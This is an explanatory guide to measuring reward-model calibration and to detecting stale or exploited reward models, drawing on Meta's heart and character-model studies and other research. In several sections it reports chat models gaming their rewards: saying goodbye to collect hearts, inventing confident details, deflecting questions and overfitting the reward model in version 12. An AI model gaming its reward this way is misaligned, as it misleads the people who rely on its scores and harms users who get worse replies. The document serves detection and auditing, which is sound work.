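This model is overconfident: its high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of replies in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed}_b - \text{predicted}_b\bigr|$$

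Here it is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.075. The Brier score is the average squared error of the individual predictions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

If every reply in a bin has the same prediction, the Brier score is 0.241. Lower is better for both measures.

A model can get a low ECE without learning anything. Users liked 48.5% of the replies, so a model that predicted 48.5% for every reply would have an ECE of zero. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports ECE but doesn't use it to decide which model is better. The Brier score also reflects whether the predictions separate good replies from bad. Wren's model scores only slightly better than the constant prediction, which has a Brier score of 0.250.

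ECE also overstates calibration error in small samples because it includes gaps that arise by chance. With 1,000 replies in these four bins, a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.02.

When the test uses comparisons, the preferred reply shouldn't always be listed first, because the first reply would then win 100% of the time in every bin, whatever the model predicts. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by entering each pair twice, once in each order. On the public RewardBench comparisons, its models had ECEs below 0.1. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, and were slightly overconfident in their predictions further from 50%.

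### Good ranking with bad probabilities, and the reverse

Evaluators usually measure a reward model by how well it ranks replies. For likes and dislikes, the standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen liked reply scores higher than a randomly chosen disliked one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The table compares two extreme models on a set of replies, half of which users liked.

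| Model | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 99% for every liked reply and 98% for every disliked one | 1.0 | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| Predicts 50% for every reply | 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 |

An operator choosing the best of several drafts would want the model in the top row, even though its probabilities are badly wrong. They are also easy to fix, since changing 99% to 100% and 98% to 0% would make them perfect. Relabeling can't help the other model because its probabilities contain no information about which replies are good.

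Real reward models can come close to the top row. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million comparisons. It picked the better reply 95% of the time on RM-Bench, a public benchmark. But when they passed its scores for single answers through the logistic function, the average prediction was 0.90, while only 47% of the answers were correct. Training on comparisons doesn't determine what a single score means, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before using such scores for safety decisions.

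More accurate reward models are usually better calibrated too. Thies and colleagues found that the two tended to go together on RewardBench 2, most strongly for safety and staying on topic, and least for mathematics and precise instructions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a general model with 70% accuracy and an ECE of 0.27, and a specially trained one with 91% and 0.05. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable first guide to calibration, but Wren still has to measure both.

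### Meta's reward model for heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to attach a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts, checked it against live reactions and then used it to train a chat model.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. A regression related new users' first-day reactions to whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how much they used the app that first day. The odds of returning were 1.08 times as high when the share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher. The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If 30% of users normally return, an odds ratio of 1.08 corresponds to 31.6%, a modest difference. The regression doesn't show that hearts make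 people return, and it doesn't test whether hearts or returning reflect wellbeing.

Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a million random messages would contain about 1,000 with hearts. Meta instead built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. Each example included up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply and a label of 1 or 0. Each heart applies to a single reply, with no alternative to compare it with. In a side experiment on public data, training on unpaired labels like these reduced accuracy at choosing the preferred reply by only about 3%.

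On 5,000 later conversations, the heart model had an AUROC of 0.85, and its scores were only weakly correlated with reply length (0.10). For calibration, Han and colleagues say only that they checked that the curves "look reasonable", and they give no ECE or Brier score. If hearts occurred at their natural rate in those 5,000 conversations, there would be about five, far too few to draw a calibration curve.

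The best-known result concerns whole versions of the chatbot. The researchers had ten versions answer the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the heart model's scores for each version, and compared the averages with changes in the live heart rate in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions are few, however. The usual 95% interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ pairs is

$$\tanh\left(\text{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

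which here runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. That still indicates a useful predictor. But a correlation is no evidence of calibration, because it would be just as high if every predicted change were ten times too large. In addition, Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly on the heart score, so none of them had had the chance to learn what the heart model wrongly rewards.

Meta then trained three otherwise identical versions with different weights on the heart score, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each answered at least a million live prompts.

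| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average heart score on fixed prompts | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live hearts (95% interval) | – | +9.7% (0.7 to 18.7) | +28% (19 to 37) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart score rose by 18% and 33%, so it ordered the versions correctly but may have overstated the gains. The intervals are too wide to be sure, and they probably still understate the uncertainty, because they treat every prompt as independent even though some users sent many.

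Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because helpfulness was scored by a Bradley–Terry model, whose scores have no natural zero. Differences in score are easier to interpret. At the highest weight, the average score fell by 0.25 points. If every reply lost that much, the model would predict that people prefer the old reply 56% of the time. For a loss of 0.07 points, it would predict about 52%.

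The most revealing change was that both versions trained on hearts said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Both versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes answered unclear messages with one affectionate farewell after another. When a user said their day was going badly, the original reply asked what was on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply offered encouragement and a list of resources.

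Replies also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. So the signal had its largest effect in the conversations that matter most for an emotionally responsive agent. The early farewells are the opposite of what De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, which tried to keep users from leaving.

Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score to block bad releases, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. These checks are warranted because the heart model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals, and the farewells would have raised a version's score.

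### Correcting for an inflated share of positives

Meta's training set had about 100 times the natural share of hearts, which makes the raw probabilities far too high. The average raw score of the version without heart training was 0.0221, about 22 times the live rate. An operator can correct this if it knows both shares. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a heart are the odds before seeing the reply multiplied by a factor for how much the reply resembles those that get hearts. Adding positives changes only the starting odds, so the correction replaces them:

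$$\text{live odds} = \text{raw odds} \times \frac{0.001/0.999}{0.1/0.9} \approx \text{raw odds} \times 0.009$$

A raw score of 0.5 means odds of 1. The corrected odds are 0.009, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

| Raw score | Corrected probability of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits the general formula to a 2002 paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) writes it in terms of an oversampling ratio, which is about 111 for hearts. The formula assumes that the added positives are typical positives and that the remaining negatives are a random sample of all negatives. If Wren had dropped angry conversations from its negatives, for example, multiplying by a constant wouldn't undo the distortion. *Optimal Downsampling for Imbalanced Classification with Generalized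 Linear Models* (2024) lists alternatives, such as giving each remaining negative more weight during training.

The correction never changes which of two replies scores higher, but it can change which of two versions has the higher average. Suppose every reply from version A has a raw score of 0.5. Version B has 60% of its replies at 0.1 and 40% at 0.9, for a lower average of 0.42. After correction, A should get hearts on 0.9% of replies and B on 3.1%. An operator that wants hearts would choose the wrong version if it averaged raw scores, so it should correct each score before averaging.

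When reactions are rare, even an uninformative model can also score well on the usual measures. A model that always predicts zero hearts has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.001. Wren should compare the reward model's Brier score with that of a constant prediction at the natural rate. It should also use bins with equal numbers of hearts, because bins of equal width would put nearly every reply in the lowest one.

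### Whether rewording changes the verdict

A reward model may be well calibrated on clean test data and still react to things that shouldn't matter, such as typing errors. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing the style or wording of a comparison while trying to keep its meaning. Five of its ten changes affect the prompt: added emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant link, and typing errors. The other five affect the replies: synonyms, greater length, headings and lists, translation, and translation combined with headings and lists.

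For each comparison, the auditor records the reward model's confidence in the reply that people preferred, both before and after the change. The difference, $\Delta_i$, is positive when confidence falls. Using the same comparison twice removes most of the variation between easy and hard cases. The effect size is the mean of $\Delta_i$ divided by its standard deviation.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the fall. If the change made no systematic difference, each $\Delta_i$ would be as likely to be positive as negative. The auditor therefore flips the signs at random many times, recalculates the test statistic each time and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original statistic. If this happens in $c$ of $B$ rounds, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. Suppose Wren tests 400 comparisons and finds an average fall of 2 percentage points with a standard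 deviation of 20, an effect size of 0.1. If 227 of 9,999 random rounds match or exceed the original statistic, the p-value is 0.023.

That would pass as a single test at the 5% level, but Wren would be running ten. Zang and colleagues use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported faults. With ten tests, the ordinary procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.005, the next with 0.010 and so on up to 0.05. It reports every result up to the last one that passes. Wren's result would count only if at least four of the other changes also had small p-values. The version in *Reward Auditor* also adjusts these limits according to how many real effects seem likely among prompt changes and among reply changes. A model fails only if the effect also exceeds a tolerance that the operator chooses.

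Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on the chat comparisons in RM-Bench. The table shows how many had a statistically significant fall in confidence after each of six changes.

| Change | Models affected, of 26 |
|---|---|
| Translating the replies | 22 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 20 |
| Adding an irrelevant link to the prompt | 13 |
| Adding typing errors to the prompt | 11 |
| Adding headings and lists to the replies | 9 |
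| Making the replies longer | 4 |

Only four models had no significant drop under any of the ten changes. Models were steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. The typing errors are a particular worry for Wren, because upset people often make them.

The faults also seem to affect training. Zang and colleagues took five reward models with low risk on this audit and five with high risk, and used each to train chat models on both clean and altered data. The riskier the reward model, the more often the chat model trained on altered data lost to its clean counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The link is probably real, but its strength is uncertain because there were only ten reward models, and choosing them from the two ends of the range tends to inflate a correlation.

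The audit measures stability, which is different from calibration. If a model is 90% confident where only 70% of people agree, a change that lowers its confidence to 70% improves its calibration. Synonyms are also risky in emotional conversations. Replacing "sad" with "depressed" may turn an ordinary remark into a clinical one, in which case the reward model's confidence should change. Wren should have clinicians check a sample of the rewritten replies before it treats a fall in confidence as a fault.

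### Distressed users, other languages and long conversations

A reward model can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong for a small group. Suppose it predicts that users will like 60% of replies, whether or not they are in distress, and overall they do. If the 95% of users who are not in distress like 61% of replies and the 5% who are in distress like 41%, the prediction for distressed users is 19 points too high.

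*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calculates ECE separately within each group and reports the highest value. When groups are small, this value can be high by chance. If Wren checked 20 groups with 100 labels each, the worst group would typically appear about 10 points off even if the model were perfectly calibrated and the true rate were near 50% in every group. Wren should choose a few groups in advance and collect new labels for any that look poorly calibrated. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for miscalibrated groups without a list from the operator. Meta uses it in hundreds of models.

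An obvious check is whether calibration differs by language. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a LLaMA 3 model answering exam questions had an ECE of 4.6% in English and 23.1% on average in other languages, where it was underconfident. The gap was under 2 points for Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages. These were chat models judging their own answers, but *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) finds the same failure in models built to output probabilities for decisions. A cutoff that Wren chose on English conversations may therefore reject too many or too few replies in Swahili.

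Long conversations may be harder still. *LongRM* (2025) tested reward models on questions about documents and on synthetic reasoning. Most did well with less than 1,000 tokens of text (about 750 English words), but all fell below 50% accuracy at 4,000 tokens. Models did better in *MemoryRewardBench* (2026), where most stayed above 50% up to 64,000 tokens, although many became inconsistent beyond 32,000 when the researchers swapped the order of the options. Neither study used emotional conversations or measured calibration, but a model that does no better than chance should predict probabilities near 50%, and Wren can check whether its own does. Some reward models can't take a long history into account at all. Meta's heart model received at most ten earlier turns, so it would have missed a bereavement the user mentioned before those.

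The user's identity can shift the score too. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the race or gender in a prompt and found that the reward model scored the same reply about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white or male user. That constant difference cancels out in training methods that compare replies to the same prompt, but it remains in a dashboard that averages scores across users. Such a dashboard could show a version improving merely because more men were using it.

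### Recalibrating the scores

An operator can often repair probabilities without retraining the reward model. Platt scaling fits two numbers on labeled examples:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(p_{\text{old}}) + b\bigr)$$

Here $\text{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. An $a$ below 1 pulls extreme predictions toward 0.5, and $b$ shifts all predictions up or down. For the 1,000 replies in the first example, the best fit is about $a$ = 0.49 and $b$ = −0.14, which lowers a prediction of 0.9 to 0.72. The base-rate correction for hearts is the special case with $a$ = 1 and $b$ = −4.7. Temperature scaling is a simpler method that adjusts only $a$. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it was often the most effective method for image and text classifiers.

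Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the error except that a higher raw score should never mean a lower probability. In the same example, it would replace the four predictions with the observed shares, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70. If users had liked only 50% of the replies in the top bin, it would merge that bin with the one below and give both 0.53. Because it assumes so little, it needs more data than Platt scaling, which is the safer choice for a group with a few hundred labels. With either method, Wren has to measure the result on examples it didn't use for the fit.

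Neither method can make a reward model rank replies better. If the model scores flattery above an honest answer to the same prompt, it will still do so after recalibration. Fitting distressed users separately is also risky because it better estimates what they will approve of, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to show what can happen when a chat model learns that. Wren can use the separate fit to audit the reward without adding it to training.

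### When the chat model changes

Wren fits its correction on replies from the current chat model, but training will change that model. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured whether a reward model stays calibrated as the chat model changes. Their reward model, which their company FuturixAI built, estimates the probability that the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They fitted its two Platt numbers on 1,024 labeled answers from four chat models, then kept those numbers fixed while using the reward to train a fifth, the small Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps. They checked all 25,600 answers Qwen3-1.7B wrote during training against an answer key that the reward model had no access to.

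The ECE on those answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a similar judge that took its probabilities directly from an ordinary language model. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true success rate throughout training, so the chat model wasn't learning to raise its reward without giving better answers. Its accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% reached by training with the answer key itself.

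Calibration was worse when the problems changed. On a set of problems that the chat model mostly failed, the average predicted probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. On programming tasks, only 74% of the answers that the uncorrected reward model scored above 0.9 were right. The correction fitted to mathematics problems still helped a little on these tasks, but refitting it on 100 labeled programming answers cut the ECE further, from 0.142 to 0.090.

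These results come from one training run with one small chat model, and family quarrels have no answer key as mathematics does. The closest substitute for a key is to have people compare replies from each new version without seeing the scores, then measure how often they choose the reply that the reward model favors. If the reward model's average confidence is 80% and people agree with it 70% of the time, 400 comparisons would be enough to detect the gap. Wren would need a separate sample to find an error confined to family quarrels.

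## Detecting a stale or exploited reward model

A reward model that passes its calibration checks in March can be wrong by June for two reasons. Users may have started bringing different problems or writing in ways the old labels don't cover. Or training may have pushed the chat model toward replies that the reward model overrates. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the reward as stale in the first case and exploited by the chat model in the second.

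Suppose Wren's reward model learned from comparisons in which people preferred replies that named the user's feeling. If many new users find this patronizing, the reward model is stale. If version B names a feeling in every sentence because each mention raises the score, B is exploiting the reward model. New labels help in both cases, but in the second Wren also has to deal with B, which has already learned to do this. *Controllable AI* points out that a KL penalty doesn't repair a reward that is already stale or exploitable.

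### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of reward models in continuous use. It describes the chat model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

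After the launch, each cycle began with recent conversations. Meta filtered them for safety and privacy, removed near-duplicates and capped any one character at 3% of the sample. Annotators then chose the more engaging of two replies, either in a finished conversation (static data) or while chatting with the character themselves (interactive data). Meta trained reward models on these choices and used those models to train the next version. A seven-day A/B test then compared that version with the current one, typically with 10% of traffic on each.

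The tests measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is how regularly the average user was active during the week, and depth is the average engagement among users who were active. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The depth figures need some caution, because depth also rises when a version drives away its lightest users.

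Engagement was also Meta's goal, and the A/B tests did not measure wellbeing. A version that kept lonely users talking late into the night would have counted as a success. We can therefore learn a lot from the results about how reward models fail, but they provide almost no evidence of whether users were better off.

### Accuracy on the next batch of labels

Between September and December 2024, Meta retrained its reward model on four successive batches of labels, adding each batch to the earlier ones. It then tested each resulting model on every batch. The table shows how often each model picked the reply that annotators preferred in static data.

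| Trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| 18 October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| 18 November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| 29 December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model's accuracy fell from 0.725 on its own batch to 0.572 on the next, less than four weeks later. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. On interactive data, its accuracy fell from 0.608 to 0.503, no better than guessing.

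Each batch probably contained conversations and replies unlike those in earlier batches. The October batch was not simply noisier, because the model trained with it reached 0.721. People's preferences are also unlikely to have reversed, because the December model fits all four batches about equally well. That would be difficult if the same kind of reply had won in September and lost in December. Nie and colleagues also conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. They credit consistent annotation guidelines for how little adding new batches reduced accuracy on old ones.

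The September model's accuracy dropped immediately and then stayed flat, at 0.572, 0.558 and 0.575. Because the labels fitted poorly as soon as the next batch arrived, Wren should test its reward model at every release. An operator could retrain every six months if accuracy declined gradually.

Training on older prompts was also less effective. Meta trained the same starting model twice, once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

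### How many people should label each comparison

Label noise can hide a change in a reward model's accuracy. Meta had three annotators judge each comparison in one set. On comparisons where all three agreed, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. When the test used one randomly chosen annotator's label for each comparison, the same model scored 59.0% before and after training.

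Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong, a reward model with true accuracy $a$ will appear to have an accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

With 30% of labels wrong, a real improvement in accuracy from 67% to 71% looks like a rise from 56.8% to 58.4%. A fall shrinks in the same way, so noisy labels can also hide a stale reward model.

Training was less sensitive to noise. A reward model trained on one random label per comparison scored 71.0% on the unanimous test set, about as well as one trained only on unanimous labels. Wren should therefore pay for three opinions on each comparison in its audits and one on each comparison it uses for training. But unanimous comparisons are easier than average, and they leave out the family quarrels that annotators disagree about. Wren should report how often its annotators agree, and check the reward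 model's probabilities on the disputed comparisons separately.

### The failure of version 12

Before each release, Meta calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from Meta's staff and contractors. In the A/B test, breadth rose only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised depth by 18.2%.

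Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, meaning training had pushed the chat model into replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Meta then capped the win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a wide gap between the two traffic sources as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again.

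Other operators shouldn't simply copy the 65% ceiling, because it rests largely on one failed version and because a win rate ignores how much better each reply is. If people would choose the new version's reply 55% of the time on every prompt, a perfect reward model would score that reply slightly higher every time, for a win rate of 100%. Before the launch, reward models gave new versions win rates of 53.6–57.6% while human comparisons gave 50.2–52.5%, but for the same reason, this gap isn't suspicious in itself. A better check compares the reward model's average predicted probability that people will choose the new version's reply with how often they do.

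The gap between results on user and internal traffic is stronger evidence that the reward model is stale or exploited. A real improvement may help some users more than others, but it should seldom win by a wide margin in one group and lose clearly in another.

### Biases in users' reactions

Meta also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these models mostly agreed with the main reward model, and their scores trended upward from version 7 to version 12. They would probably have given no warning of version 12's failure. Nie and colleagues found four biases in them:

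- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The models therefore favor long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can make good predictions by recognizing the use, without judging the reply.
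- The models give too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns and too little to the latest reply.

The first bias is especially harmful in emotional conversations. When the woman describes her sister's silence, the best reply may be to ask what happened before it began, but she is unlikely to rate a question. Meta decided not to use these predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning and uses them only as additional scores when choosing replies for training data.

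### Why true quality stops rising

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 has a partial explanation in ordinary chance. Suppose a reward score is the sum of a reply's true quality and an unrelated random error. Choosing the highest-scoring replies then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in quality is

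$$\text{quality gain} = \text{score gain} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

When quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, replies that score 2 points above average are on average only 1 point better. This explains why the reward score exaggerates progress, but not why quality eventually falls, since under this formula more selection always improves quality. The fall must have another cause, perhaps that the reward model makes larger errors on the unusual replies that heavy optimization produces.

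For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a slightly different curve from the one for best-of-$n$ sampling:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the fitted constants differ from those for best-of-$n$. The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. An operator without a gold score can't fit this curve directly, but some of the other results are useful:

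- Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores that training could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were barely better than chance.
- A larger chat model gained less from training but did not overoptimize more.
- A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model, though this may depend on the training settings.

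*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train the chat model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. Correcting for reply length did not fix this and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues have since linked the safe distance to the amount of data. They recommend increasing the permitted KL divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units. This suggests that the two failures are linked. If most of Wren's comparisons no longer fit its users, it has less useful data, and a distance that was safe in March may be too far in June.

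### How much of a higher reward is real

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measure exploitation with a capture index, the share of the reward gain that better quality doesn't support:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{true gain}}{\text{proxy gain}}$$

The proxy gain is the rise in the reward model's score, and it must be in the same units as the gain in true quality, such as standard deviations. If training raises true quality by 0.4 and the reward score by 1.0, the capture index is 1 − 0.4/1.0, or 0.6, so 60% of the apparent improvement isn't real. An index of 0 means that all of the gain is real, and an index above 1 means that quality has fallen. The ratio is unstable when the reward score has barely changed, so the researchers calculated the index only for proxy gains of at least 0.25.

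A high index doesn't prove that the chat model has found a particular trick, because random errors alone would give an index of 0.5 in the example with equal variances. A rise during training is more informative. In one of the study's runs, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600.

The experiment used small chat models from the Qwen and Llama families and two reward models built on the same families. Both reward models were trained on the same pool of comparisons and were 79.8% accurate. The researchers used the average score from two larger reward models as a proxy for true quality. After training, they asked the chat models ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

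| Chat model | Reward model | Capture index | Left factual questions unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 98% | 30% |

Between 41% and 66% of the reward gain came without any improvement in quality. True quality mostly leveled off instead of falling, so a chart of quality alone would not have looked alarming, even as the reward kept rising.

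The two reward models also produced opposite bad habits in the chat models, a difference that the two accuracy figures could not have predicted. Before training, the Qwen chat model invented details in 83% of its answers about nonexistent things, and the Llama chat model in 95%. Training against the Qwen reward model, which scored confident specifics highly, made this slightly worse. The Llama reward model scored signs of diligence highly, and chat models trained against it often explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it.

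Sycophancy did not grow in any of the four combinations. Neither reward model gave higher scores to replies that accepted a user's wrong answer, but neither penalized them much. Wang and colleagues suspect that sycophancy would grow under a reward model that favored agreement. Shapira and colleagues found that the public reward models they tested did favor agreement on some prompts.

In an emotional conversation, the app might confidently explain why the sister has gone silent, which would be equivalent to inventing a study. It might also deflect by answering every question with advice to see a therapist. Wren should test for both after each round of training, using questions that no one could answer from the conversation and questions that the app can reasonably answer.

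Training the reward models on more comparisons reduced the problem. When the system chose the best of 64 drafts, the average capture index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 comparisons to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. The study trained only small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and used only English prompts. The exact percentages may not hold for a commercial system, but the study's finding that equally accurate reward models can lead to opposite habits is a good reason to check more than their accuracy.

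### Frequent mild audits and rare severe ones

Wang and colleagues then tested audits during training. For a random share of replies, they replaced the reward model's score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had overrated the reply by more than a set amount. They lowered the penalty rate as audits became more frequent, keeping the penalty rate times the chance of an audit constant. Separate models then judged how often the trained chat model's replies beat those it wrote before training.

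| Replies audited | Fine rate | Win rate over the starting model | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by about 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency, while rare severe audits barely improved on having none. One likely reason is that a rare, very large penalty lets a few replies dominate a training update.

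The comparison did not hold the number of gold scores constant. Auditing 20% of replies takes ten times as many as auditing 2%, which matters a great deal if people provide them. More frequent audits also bring more gold scores into training, but a version that used gold scores for 5% of replies without fines reached only 68.0%, so the fines probably account for most of the benefit at that frequency.

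Wren's audits measure the reward model from outside and don't fine anyone, so the result applies to them only loosely. A simpler reason for Wren to audit often is that it would find problems sooner. Suppose it can afford 5,200 labeled comparisons a year. If it labels 2,600 every six months and version B starts exploiting the reward model two weeks after an audit, Wren won't find out for another 24 weeks. If it labels 100 a week, each week's accuracy will have a margin of error of about 9 points, but a CUSUM chart can combine the weekly results and reveal a lasting fall much sooner. At least some of the audited replies should be chosen at random, because chat models may learn to avoid giving replies that a predictable rule would select.

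### Telling the two failures apart

At each release, Wren can collect fresh labels in a way that separates staleness from exploitation. Suppose it trained its reward model in March on version A's replies and is considering version B in June. It needs three sets of 600 comparisons:

1. Pairs of replies that version A wrote in March, which annotators judge again in June.
2. Pairs of replies from version A to conversations from June.
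3. Replies from version A paired with replies from version B, also to conversations from June.

Wren removes the version names and shuffles the order of the replies. The table shows what it might find in each case.

| Measure | Stale reward model | Exploited reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A's replies from March | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy on A's replies to June conversations | 60% | 71% |
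| People who prefer B's reply to A's | 52% | 54% |
| Average probability that the reward model gives B's reply | 53% | 66% |

In the first case, accuracy has fallen even on replies from the old version, so training version B can't be the cause. The reward model still fits the March comparisons when people judge them again, which means the conversations have changed more than people's preferences have. If accuracy had fallen on the March comparisons too, that would probably mean preferences had shifted.

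In the second case, the reward model still works on version A but overrates version B by 12 points. Wren can calculate a rough capture index from this with the Bradley–Terry formula. The predicted preference of 66% corresponds to a score gap of 0.66 and the observed 54% to a gap of 0.16, so the index is 1 − 0.16/0.66, or about 0.76. This works only if the reward model's probabilities were accurate for version A. The index is also imprecise. With 600 comparisons, the true share who prefer B could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 58%, which gives an index between about 0.5 and 1. Both failures can occur together, and then all but the first measure will look bad.

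Wren should next run the old and retrained reward models on the same batch, using comparisons that neither was trained on. Suppose the retrained model is right and the old one wrong on 90 of 600 comparisons, and the reverse is true on 50. The retrained model is then nearly 7 points more accurate, and chance would very rarely produce such an uneven split. Wren should also run the retrained model on old batches to check that it hasn't lost what it learned from the earlier labels.

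### A second reward model from another family

Collecting labels is slow, but Wren can score every reply with two reward models at little cost. It trains the second on the same comparisons as the first, but starts from a language model made by a different company. If version B's average score rises by 0.8 standard deviations on the first reward model but only 0.2 on the second, Wren should have people label more of B's replies.

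The change in this gap matters more than its size. Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored replies from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this bias did not grow with training. In one experiment, a fixed disagreement threshold flagged 5% of replies at the start and 8.2% on average over training, as the chat model moved away from its starting point.

The second reward model is useful for detection, but it may not help as part of the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed combining several reward models during training. But when Wang and colleagues rewarded the lower of two scores from reward models of different families, the win rate was 61.4%, compared with 66.6% without any remedy. An operator that trains on the second model's scores also loses it as an independent check. Even an independent model can't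 detect faults in labels that both models learned from.

### Counting style features

Exploitation often first appears as a change in style. Meta tracks features such as length, emojis and stock phrases in replies that annotators chose and rejected, replies it selected for training, and the chat model's output after each training stage. At one point, 4.14% of replies contained "OMG". If a feature increases sharply after reinforcement learning but not after earlier stages, the reward is a likely cause.

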